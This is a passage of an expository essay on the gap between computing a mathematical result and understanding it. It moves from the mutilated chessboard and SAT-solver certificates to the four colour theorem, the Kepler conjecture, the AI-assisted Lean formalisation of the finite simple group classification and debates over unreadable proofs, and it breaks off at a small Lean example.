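# Computing a result and understanding it: can human minds grasp what machines work out?

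## What is the difference between computing an answer and understanding it?

Computing a result means obtaining it by following a fixed procedure, while understanding it means grasping why it holds. People who worked out a hard answer by hand usually learned some of the reasons for it along the way. A computer can produce an answer that people can confirm is correct, even though nobody can say why it is true. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, expect mathematicians to face this situation more often as the ability to prove theorems separates from the reasoning people need to discover and understand the proofs. How much this separation matters depends on its cause. Machine results may be too long, human minds may have limits that no effort can remove, or people may not yet have done the work of explaining the results.

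### Dominoes on a chessboard

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black posed a puzzle that shows the difference on a small scale. A chessboard has two diagonally opposite corner squares removed, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them all?

A program can settle this by search. It lays one domino after another, backs up whenever an uncovered square has no free neighbour, and reports "no" when it has tried every possibility. On a four-by-four board, the search is short enough to do by hand. If the squares are labelled as in chess and a1 and d4 are removed, the domino covering b1 must also cover c1 or b2, so the search starts there.

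| Choice | Dominoes that must follow | Square left without a partner |
|---|---|---|
| b1 with c1, a2 with b2 | d1–d2, c2–c3 | d3 |
| b1 with c1, a2 with a3 | d1–d2, a4–b4, c3–c4 | d3 |
| b1 with b2 | a2–a3, a4–b4, c3–c4, d2–d3, c1–d1 | c2 |

There are no other choices, so the small board has no covering.

A different argument is based on the colours of the squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them from the full-sized board leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A domino covers one black square and one white wherever it is placed, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. They therefore cannot cover the board.

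Four people might all answer "no" to Black's question but differ in how well they understand the answer. One of them has only the answer, perhaps from a guess or a program's output, which is a weak reason to trust it. Puzzles like this one are routinely handled by SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any combination of true and false can satisfy a list of logical conditions. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) recall in *Apply All, Prove Once* that early developers found bugs in their solvers well after release. The mistakes stayed hidden because a solver that reported "no solution" showed so little of its working. Since 2016, the main annual competition for solvers has required a proof along with the answer.

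Someone who trusts a computer's check of a proof can know that the answer is right without reading any of the steps. In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, Heule, Kiesl and Biere produced a proof that a 50-by-50 chessboard with two opposite corners removed cannot be covered with dominoes. They converted the proof into a more elementary form with nearly 19 million steps, trimmed it, and checked it with a program that had itself been formally proved correct. The check took under half an hour.

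Following an argument means confirming each of its steps. Any reader who worked through the three rows of the table has done so, and can be certain about the four-by-four board. But the table doesn't help with the six-by-six board, and the reader would have to start again.

We can tell that the fourth person understands why the answer is no because that person can also answer related questions. The colour argument applies to every board with an even number of squares to a side. It also shows that the obstacle disappears if the two missing corners are on the same side of the board, since one is black and the other white. The covering is then easy to find, with three dominoes along the shortened row and four along each of the others. The mathematician Ralph Gomory proved that dominoes can cover the board after the removal of any two squares of opposite colours.

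The puzzle doesn't present colour as a clue, and solver programs aren't given it. Heule and colleagues point out that the usual translation of the puzzle into logic has one variable for each possible domino position and a rule that each square must be covered exactly once. The 2018 competition used boards from 15 to 20 squares a side, and no solver settled the two largest within the limit of 5,000 seconds. Bryant and colleagues report that for a board with 20 squares a side, the solver Kissat needs a proof of more than 65 million clauses, the elementary statements of such a proof. They then added a running count to the proof that tracks the mismatch between white and black squares column by column. With that count, boards of up to about 140 squares a side take fewer than a million clauses. People miss the colour idea too, but according to *Insight into the ten-penny problem*, Kaplan and Simon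 found that more people solved the puzzle when its crucial features stood out more.

Still, a short proof is not the same as understanding. While reading proofs from an experimental solver, Heule and colleagues noticed a second brief argument that has nothing to do with colour. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. Anyone who had a complete covering with the first pattern could swap in the second, so a search can ignore the first. Excluding this pattern and one other shrinks the search enough for an ordinary solver to finish it easily. But the solver still has to work through the remaining cases, and someone who knows only the swaps cannot explain why those cases all fail.

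### Algorithms, proofs and predictions

The search for a covering is an algorithm, a finite list of instructions that are each simple enough for a machine to carry out without judgement. A result is computable if some algorithm yields it, however long that takes. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the exact definition that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing worked out in the last century. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A function *f* from whole numbers to whole numbers is computable if some Turing machine, started with any whole number *n* on its tape, stops with *f*(*n*) on the tape. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this definition captures everything people informally mean by an algorithm. The claim is philosophical because one of the two notions it equates is informal,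 and Nesterov knows of no serious counterexample.

A method can be guaranteed to find an answer and still take too long to be useful. Consider whether dominoes can exactly cover an ordinary chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The board has 108 possible positions for a domino, and a program that tried every combination of them, at a billion combinations a second, would run for about ten million billion years. A program that backtracks as soon as a square can no longer be covered solves this board easily, but that shortcut is not enough for larger boards. Mathematicians have proved that resolution, the style of reasoning many solvers use, needs proofs whose length grows exponentially with the size of the board. Even when an answer is computable in principle, whether a machine can feasibly compute it depends on the ideas built into the method.

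Proof also has an exact definition. A formal proof is an argument that a person or program has written out in full in a logical language, so that a machine can check every step. Nesterov credits David Hilbert with defining it as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements in the list, *A* and "*A* implies the new statement". To Nesterov's knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article that keeps strictly to this form.

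A formal proof may contain the explanatory idea or lack it. Paulson (1996), in *A simple formalization and proof for the mutilated chess board*, formalised the impossibility in Isabelle, a proof assistant (software in which people write and check formal proofs). His proofs were straightforward apart from some lemmas about the sizes of finite sets, and he concluded that a good choice of formalisation matters. A machine can check both his proof and the 19-million-step one, and in both cases passing the check shows that the proof is valid.

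Finally, a prediction is an output about a new case based on patterns in earlier cases. Nesterov's example is a neural network that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The network computes its answer by a definite procedure, a long series of matrix multiplications, but nobody can tell from the matrices which features of the picture determined the answer. There is also no proof to check. A network trained on thousands of damaged chessboards might well output "no" for Black's question, but the only reason to believe that answer would be the network's record on other boards.

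### What philosophers count as understanding

Philosophers of science were once wary of the notion of understanding. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern theory of explanation, thought of it as a psychological satisfaction that a bad explanation can supply as well as a good one. Later writers have mostly agreed that bad explanations can satisfy people, but not that understanding is just this satisfaction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts, Henk de Regt distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. The small thrill that many people get from the colour argument is therefore no evidence that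 they have understood it.

De Regt's own account ties understanding to intelligible theories. Roughly, a theory is intelligible to scientists when they can see what follows from it without an exact calculation. To apply this test to the dominoes, we could ask someone whether dominoes can cover a 100-by-100 board, again with two opposite corners removed, and see whether the answer comes at once.

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. By this standard, someone does not understand the domino puzzle if they know that a domino covers two squares, that neighbouring squares differ in colour and that the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but do not see how these facts are connected. More controversially, Kvanvig also holds that a person can come to understand something by luck. In his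 example, a reader's dyslexia turns every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth, and the reader understands the history as a result. Critics such as Duncan Pritchard reply that nobody comes to understand the world by this kind of accident. Their objection is strong for history, where the reader has no independent way to check, but much weaker for the dominoes, because a person who grasps the colour argument can see for themselves that it works, even if they found it in a misprinted book.

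For Stephen Grimm, understanding is mainly about dependence, meaning how one thing would change if another did. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014), he holds that the primary object of understanding is the actual causal relationships in the world, or more broadly the modal ones, which concern what could or must be the case. Mathematics needs the broader wording, since nothing *causes* a covering of the board to be impossible. In later work Grimm compares what the mind grasps to a "mobile" map, whose user can anticipate what a change at one point will do elsewhere. On his account, then, the test is to alter the board and ask again. A harder version of the test removes the two neighbours of a corner square, which share a colour, and two squares of the other colour from somewhere else, leaving the corner itself in place. There are now 30 squares of each colour, but still no covering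 exists, because no domino can reach the corner. Anyone who has learned the colour argument as the slogan "equal colours, so it fits" will get this wrong, because the argument shows only that unequal colours rule a covering out.

Alison Hills argues that understanding requires a set of abilities she calls "cognitive control". A person may accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a vague sense of how the second claim supports the first. To understand, the person must be able to work with the connection and draw new inferences from it. For the dominoes, this means explaining the argument in one's own words and adapting it to new problems. One such problem is whether a piece that moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways, can start in one corner of a complete chessboard, visit every square once and finish in the opposite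 corner. The tour takes 63 moves and each move changes the colour under the piece, so it must finish on a different colour from the one it started on. Opposite corners are the same colour, so the tour is impossible. A person who works this out unaided has plainly understood something about the dominoes.

Kareem Khalifa thinks all this adds little. On his view, understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation, and the abilities involved are "especially unspecial", the ordinary ones scientists use when they test an explanation and discard its rivals. His test for the dominoes is whether the person knows that the mismatch of colours explains the impossibility. Bradford Skow's example of litmus paper poses a difficulty for this view. Someone can know that the paper turned red because it was dipped in acid but not understand why it turned red, because they have no idea how acid does that.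 Pritchard argues similarly that a person who hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides will go on asking questions. Grimm has replied that the demand for a mechanism can go too far. People surely understand why their eyes are watering when they know they are chopping onions, though few could describe the chemistry.

The two sides partly overlap. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that it is, because luck can spoil understanding just as it spoils knowledge, but he also asks how the act of grasping differs from ordinary belief. Khalifa's view depends on a theory of explanation, which is hard to work out for mathematics. Shmuel Winograd found a proof of the domino result that doesn't mention colour. He showed that any covering would need an odd number of vertical dominoes and an odd number of horizontal ones, and so an even number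 in all, but covering the board takes 31. If understanding is knowing a correct explanation, philosophers have to decide whether Winograd's proof, the colour argument or both explain the result.

These philosophers disagree less about machine results than it seems. None of them would say that someone who has only the answer "no" and a certificate of 19 million checked steps understands why the board has no covering. They disagree about someone who has heard from a mathematician that the colours do not balance and can repeat this but do nothing with it. Hills would say that this person does not understand, while others, including Paulina Sliwa, allow a little understanding in such cases. A workable standard can avoid this dispute by treating understanding as grasping why something holds, which people show by explaining it, adapting it and saying what would change if conditions changed. Khalifa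 can treat the ability to do these things as evidence of knowledge, and Hills can treat it as close to understanding itself.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

The best-known statement that mathematics aims at understanding is William Thurston's reply to a 1993 article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn. The article warned against speculative mathematics, and one of its examples was the work of Thurston, an American geometer and winner of the Fields Medal. It called his geometrization theorem "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". People often quote Thurston's reply without this background, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes, and so miss that he was defending his own work.

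In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston argued that mathematicians produce human understanding rather than theorems, and that their success depends on whether their work enables people to think more clearly about mathematics. His first example was the proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken that four colours suffice for any map. The proof relied on a massive computation, and mathematicians argued about it for years. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted a proof people could understand as well as the knowledge that it was true. He compared this to newcomers to computing who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise they had no use for the list. He based these claims on his impressions of his colleagues and offered no survey to support them.

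His account of his own early career is better evidence. In the 1970s Thurston proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations (a topic in geometry) and wrote them up in a conventional, forbidding style. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field, although he thought it still had many approachable questions. He had assumed that people wanted answers, but he concluded that they wanted personal understanding, along with some theorems left to take credit for. No machine was involved, but correct results in a form that few could absorb helped drive mathematicians away from the field, even though their author understood the results and could answer questions about them.

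Thurston also explained why absorbing a result takes so long. He listed seven ways to think of the derivative in calculus, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed and the best linear approximation to a function near a point. He remembered spending time and effort on each and on reconciling it with the others. Once these ideas are translated into precise formal definitions, the differences between them start to disappear. He added that he was not asking for weaker standards of proof and had nothing against formal proofs, which he judged out of reach for the time being and mostly irrelevant. That last judgement soon became dated, as Paulson formalised the domino board problem in Isabelle two years later.

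Jaffe and Quinn objected in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. One of Thurston's examples supports their caution. He wrote that experts soon believed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on the strength of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The experts were right about the ideas, but the proof still had to be checked, because its details contained a serious gap, which Wiles closed with Richard Taylor's help in 1994.

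Thurston never gave up this view. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) reproduces his remarks on receiving a prize in 2012, when he said that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding. Taken literally, this means that a theorem no person has understood is not yet part of mathematics, however many machines have checked it. Understanding also has a practical use, whether or not one goes that far. Klowden and Tao observe that a single misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, whereas an argument with a clear strategy will probably survive a local mistake, because readers who know what each part is for can repair it. For example, somebody who miscounts the colours on the damaged board as 33 and 29 still has the right idea and will soon correct the numbers.

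## Is a proof that nobody can read still a proof?

Mathematicians normally accept a proof after other mathematicians have read it. In the 1970s they began to face proofs too long for any one person to read, some produced by computers and at least one written by people. The first famous case was the proof of the four colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours.

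### How Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem

Francis Guthrie made the guess in 1852 while colouring a map of the English counties. In *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, Wilson (2016) traces the method that eventually worked to a failed 1879 proof by the barrister Alfred Kempe. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours, took one with the fewest countries, and tried to show that it cannot exist. He needed to consider only maps where exactly three countries meet at each corner, and every such map has at least one country with five sides or fewer.

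If the smallest map that needs five colours had a three-sided country, removing that country would leave a smaller map that needs only four. The country's three neighbours would use at most three of those colours, leaving a fourth for the country itself. The whole map would then need only four colours, which is a contradiction, so the smallest map that needs five has no three-sided country. Kempe dealt with four-sided countries by swapping pairs of colours elsewhere on the map until a colour became free. He thought he had dealt with five-sided countries in the same way, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found that this part of the argument fails.

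Later mathematicians kept Kempe's plan but replaced the pentagon with larger groups of countries, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, perhaps after swapping some colours. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of them, but that map cannot contain a reducible configuration.

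Heinrich Heesch devised a method of proving that a set is unavoidable by treating countries as if they carried electric charge. Paul Wernicke proved in 1904 that a map whose countries all have at least five sides must contain two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Heesch's method proves this by assuming that the map contains neither and giving each country with *k* sides a charge of 6 − *k*. A pentagon gets 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula for maps implies that the charges add up to 12. Each pentagon then gives a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, all of which have at least seven sides, and ends with zero. A heptagon would need six pentagons around it to end above zero, but then two of those pentagons would touch. Larger countries stay negative for similar reasons. No country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible.

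Proving that a configuration is reducible means checking cases. In 1913 George Birkhoff studied a diamond of four pentagons, which has a ring of six countries around it. The ring can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these extend directly to the diamond, and the others do so after some colours are swapped. A person can check all 31 by hand, but a ring of 14 countries has 199,291 such colourings.

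Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, finished their unavoidable set in June 1976. They built it by hand, using 487 rules for moving charge and examining about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries. Computers took about 1,200 hours to test some 2,000 configurations for reducibility, using programs written partly by a graduate student, John Koch. The version published in 1977 had 1,482 configurations. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working full-time would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

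The audience at Haken's first big lecture on the proof applauded politely, but many of them worried about a mistake somewhere in the printouts. Appel recalled another early talk at which listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation. Appel's daughter Laurel did find about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors, when she spent a month checking those pages. She corrected all but about fifty herself, and the rest took five days to repair. Haken was reassured that such mistakes were easy to fix, since he and Appel could replace a faulty configuration with others.

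In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof and gave up after a week. The part done by hand worried them more than the computing. They found their own proof along the same lines, with 633 configurations and 32 rules, and used a computer for both halves. Anyone can rerun it at home in a few hours. In 2004 Georges Gonthier turned this version into a formal proof of about 60,000 lines, which the proof assistant Coq checked. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses only the simplest kind of reducible configuration, but needs 2,822 of them.

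Serious doubt about the theorem ended there, but another complaint remained. The mathematician Ian Stewart had objected that the proof makes the result look like a "monstrous coincidence", because it gives no reason why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations should exist. After his own group simplified the proof, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". Edward Swart, who had been close to a proof himself, replied to the critics that if this proof explains nothing, neither does any other proof that works through a list of cases. That may be true, but it would show only that this proof is no worse than others of its kind.

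### Tymoczko's argument that the proof contains an experiment

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's work meant changing the concept of proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his reasoning. Traditionally, a proof convinces people, a mathematician can survey it, and someone could in principle write it out formally. The four colour proof is convincing and could be formalized, but it can't be surveyed, because nobody could check the reducibility calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they trust the computer, and that trust depends on empirical facts about machines and programs. The computer run therefore serves as an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that the four colour theorem was the first mathematical result known *a posteriori*, or through experience, and that mathematics had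 become open to the kinds of error found in experimental science.

Much depends on what it means to survey a proof. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko sometimes means taking in the whole at a glance and sometimes means checking every step. They borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler, who calls a proof locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps together are enough to prove the theorem. The four colour proof is globally surveyable, because a reader who hasn't checked a single configuration can still see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem. It is not locally surveyable, because nobody can check every step.

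Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. If a good mathematician writes a proof too complicated for a reader to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a computer's. Worries about error are worries about whether we have a proof at all, and give no reason to think that we have a new kind of proof. This seems right, and it defeats the claim that the concept of proof had to change. But it doesn't refute Tymoczko's other claim, which concerns how anyone *knows* that the theorem is true, because distinguishing a proof from its verification doesn't answer that question.

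Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, accepted that calculations have an empirical side but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper has to trust that they copied the digits correctly and that their attention didn't wander. On this view, Tymoczko described the grounds for the theorem fairly well but wrongly thought they set it apart from earlier mathematics.

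An episode from 1971 supports them. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran a computer centre at Brookhaven in New York, showed that the theorem would follow if one configuration, later nicknamed the horseshoe, were reducible in the simplest way. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations with this property, but Shimamoto asked for a fresh check. After 26 hours, the computer check showed that the horseshoe was not reducible in that way, so the proof failed. People found the mistake by repeating the work, as they might in a laboratory, but accountants also check sums by repeating them.

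Tyler Burge went further in his 1998 article *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*. He distinguished between experience that makes knowledge possible and experience that justifies it. Reading a proof requires eyesight, for example, but seeing the page is not part of the argument for the theorem. Burge held that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source tells them unless they have reason to doubt it, and that this entitlement doesn't depend on evidence about the source's past performance. He extended it to computers, whose outputs are intelligible and depend, at least indirectly, on human reason. Someone who learns a theorem from a computer could therefore know it *a priori*, without relying on experience for the justification.

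Even if Burge is right about the default, it is easy to find reasons for doubt, such as the bugs in early SAT solvers. Once people know about such problems, they want a second program to agree with the first, or a separate check of the output, and these are empirical grounds. Burge's argument applies best to someone with no particular reason to be suspicious, and the mathematicians of 1976 had several. Dag Prawitz seems closer to the truth about them. He agrees with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly through experience, but denies that this makes it less certain, since a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a human's.

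### From 99 per cent to a formal proof

A harder case came in 1998, when Thomas Hales announced a proof of a conjecture Johannes Kepler had made in 1611. Kepler's conjecture was that no packing of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Hales worked out part of the proof with his student Samuel Ferguson. They reduced the infinitely many possible packings to a few thousand local arrangements that might be denser. A computer then ruled these out by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest value a quantity can take under given constraints.

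The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the work to a panel of 12 referees. The full text ran to 339 pages, and the computer files to about 3 gigabytes. After four years, Riehl reports in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, the referees were 99 per cent confident in the proof but had not managed to verify everything the computer had done. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that they had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in the future. The *Annals* published a version in 2005.

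The figure of 99 per cent was a judgement, since nobody had counted how often proofs like this one turn out to be wrong. A percentage is an odd thing to find in a report on a theorem, and this one seems to fit Tymoczko's prediction that experts would be confident in a result that no expert had checked completely.

Hales was not satisfied with it, so in 2003 he started a project to produce a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. The work took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Hales first reworked the argument, using a simpler way of cutting up space that Christian Marchal had suggested, which improved the human version a little. The main change, though, was that a machine checked the whole proof, so nobody had to read the calculations that the referees had been unable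 to finish checking.

An extreme case followed in 2016, when Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a problem for which Ronald Graham had offered a prize. It concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The problem was to decide whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but becomes impossible once 7,825 is included.

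The number 7,825 is the largest in several triples, including 5,180, 5,865 and 7,825 and also 625, 7,800 and 7,825. If 5,180 and 5,865 are red while 625 and 7,800 are blue, either colour for 7,825 completes a triple of a single colour. The difficult part is showing that every good colouring of the smaller numbers leads to such a clash. The number of ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825 has 2,356 digits. Heule and his colleagues split the problem into about a million pieces, which a cluster with 800 processor cores settled in about two days. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes. They also released a compressed file of 68 gigabytes from which others could reconstruct it, and another team later confirmed the result with a checking program that had been formally proved correct.

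Appel and Haken's proof at least has a strategy drawn from its subject. People can explain the role of charge on a map and why pentagons are the obstacle. The 200-terabyte proof divides the cases cleverly and lets a solver finish each one, a strategy that would work equally well for problems unrelated to squares. It does not explain why the colouring first fails at 7,825 rather than at a number ten times larger. Still, the claim is simple and the check is complete, so it would be strange to call the question open.

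### A human proof that hardly anyone has read

People have also produced proofs too long to read. One example is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

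About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups over several decades. It fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, though Scientific American reported that some people put it closer to 10,000 pages. Four experts later published a 350-page overview. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but a gap remained, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed more than 1,200 pages to close it in 2004. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker present the classification as a chance to study the role of trust and consensus in mathematics.

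This proof is a problem for Tymoczko's argument. A mathematician who uses the classification relies on the word of dozens of colleagues, some of whom have died, and how careful those colleagues were is as much an empirical question as whether a computer's circuits work. If dependence on empirical trust turns a proof into an experiment, the classification was an experiment too. Someone could reply that a community can share the work of surveying, so a proof is surveyable as long as competent people have read each part. But then it matters a great deal how well they read it, and until recently there was no independent way to test that.

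That changed on 26 October 2026, when the company Axiom Math released a formal version of the whole proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which in 24 days wrote about 43.1 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. The code follows the original proof and draws on 715 papers and books, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 360 years to read it all.

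Most of the problems Axiom found in the published papers were minor, such as typing errors, wrong table entries and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. An earlier project at Tsinghua University, *FormaTheoria* (2026), had formalised four of the theorems behind the classification and met similar slips. A Chinese report on that project, 韩's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026), points out that human readers tend to ignore such mistakes or correct them without noticing, whereas a formal version has to spell everything out. But Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, one of them serious.

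It concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. An involution is an element that undoes itself when repeated, like a reflection in a mirror. The centralizer of an involution *t* in a group *G* is the set of elements that commute with *t*, meaning that combining them with *t* in either order gives the same result. A normal subgroup is one that can be divided out to leave a smaller group. Every finite group *G* has a largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, written *O*(*G*). The group *G* is unbalanced if, for some involution with centralizer *C*, *O*(*C*) does not lie inside *O*(*G*). The theorem lists the possible unbalanced groups, and the classification uses it to show that the list of simple groups is complete.

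John Walter's proof, which mathematicians had relied on since 1986, depended on a false claim. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), identifies the counterexample as PSL₂(49), a group of 58,800 elements built from two-by-two matrices. The group is small by the standards of the subject, yet the mistake went uncorrected for 40 years. Axiom and the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon repaired the argument by proving a new result based on Solomon's 1976 work. The unbalanced group theorem and the classification are both true.

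This story supports both sides of the argument about unreadable proofs. The experts had good general reasons to believe the theorem, which was true, and their belief survived the failure of a major step, much as Appel and Haken's proof survived its 800 mistakes. But nobody could have known in advance that the faulty step could be repaired. Thousands of pages of later mathematics assume the classification, and the mathematicians who wrote them could not protect themselves against a mistake in a paper that few of them would ever open.

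### Intelligibility or reliability

Proofs written by AI have revived the dispute. In November 2026 an Anthropic employee released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as millions of lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain it. But two leading Lean organisations confirmed that it was correct, as Landymore (2026) notes in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. De Toffoli and Duede responded in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to grasp the ideas in a proof and pass them on.

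Their main reason is that a proof gives people *non-testimonial* grounds for believing a theorem. Mathematicians often trust one another's results, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede admit that human proofs have gaps and small mistakes. They also admit that such proofs are usually thought to work because someone could turn them into formal ones, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. But they think the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to look for a different ideal.

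The classification makes the phrase "in principle" harder to rely on. Reading 15,000 pages alone breaks no law of nature, but neither does reading 43 million lines of Lean, given a long enough life. De Toffoli and Duede can say that every part of the human proof has had an author who grasped it, so a doubter could usually find someone to ask, or at least a text written to persuade a reader. Nobody can find either for the 200-terabyte proof. It's also unclear that running a proof assistant counts as taking someone's word. A person who reruns the check on their own computer doesn't have to trust whoever found the proof, but does have to trust the people who built the checker.

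Hales, by contrast, values mathematics for its consistency and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization", so he welcomes AI that can turn papers into formal proofs. This naturally appeals to someone who waited four years for a verdict of 99 per cent certainty on his own proof. It should also appeal to anyone who uses a theorem without reading its proof, as nearly everyone who uses the classification does.

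Some of this disagreement is only about the word "proof". By David Hilbert's definition, which Nesterov sets out, the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis is a proof, while almost nothing in the journals is. In the sense that De Toffoli and Duede prefer, the Lean code is not a proof, while almost everything in the journals is. Mathematicians read, shared and built on Walter's 1986 argument, but it was invalid, which shows why one word cannot cover both senses. De Toffoli calls such an argument a "simil-proof", as Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) mention. It has no obvious errors and may justify belief even though someone later shows it to be fallacious. If everyone distinguished "formal proof" from "intelligible proof", Hales could agree that the Riemann hypothesis still lacks an intelligible proof, and De Toffoli and Duede could agree that it has a formal one, without either side giving up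 anything it cares about.

They would still disagree about what mathematics is for, which affects whether a journal should publish a formal proof without an explanation, and whether someone who produced one has done what a department hires mathematicians to do. If the purpose is to build a stock of results that science can depend on, Gonthier finished the work on the four colour theorem in 2004. Thomas has remarked that the theorem is not fully understood, so the main work remains if the purpose is for people to share the reasons behind results. Thurston takes this second view, and so does *Epistemic Value of Proof*, which treats formal correctness as secondary to the goals of proof.

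I don't think either purpose can replace the other. De Toffoli and Duede are right that a checked answer can leave mathematicians with no new ideas to work with. But reliability matters too, since readers could understand the ideas in Walter's paper and one of those ideas was false. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians are used to being telescope and astronomer in one, and that AI is changing this. Her comparison leaves room for both purposes, because astronomers want reliable telescopes and also want to understand what they see through them.

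On a third view, even a short and lucid proof from a machine would be a loss. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, holds that the practice of mathematics is an end in itself, as playing well is for an athlete, and that writing an argument out is an irreplaceable part of coming to understand it. A machine that wrote clearly enough would meet De Toffoli and Duede's requirements but not Weinreich's, because he objects to people no longer doing the work.

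## How can people check a result they cannot follow?

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that the 21-digit number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. By one account, finding those factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone with a pencil can check them in under an hour, because the multiplication needs only 108 products of single digits and some addition. The person checking doesn't need to know how Cole found the factors, or to trust him. But the multiplication doesn't explain why 2⁶⁷ − 1 has smaller factors when 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime.

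Cole's factors are a certificate, meaning extra information that makes an answer quick to verify. A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem.

### How Lean checks a proof

Someone working in Lean writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small part of the program, the kernel, decides whether the proof is valid. A complete example takes two lines:

```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = 2 * k + 1

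theorem seven_is_odd : IsOdd 7 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines an odd number as one that equals 2*k* + 1 for some natural number *k*. The second gives the theorem's name, its statement ("7 is odd"), and its proof. The proof is a pair consisting of the number 3 and the word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves that a thing equals itself.

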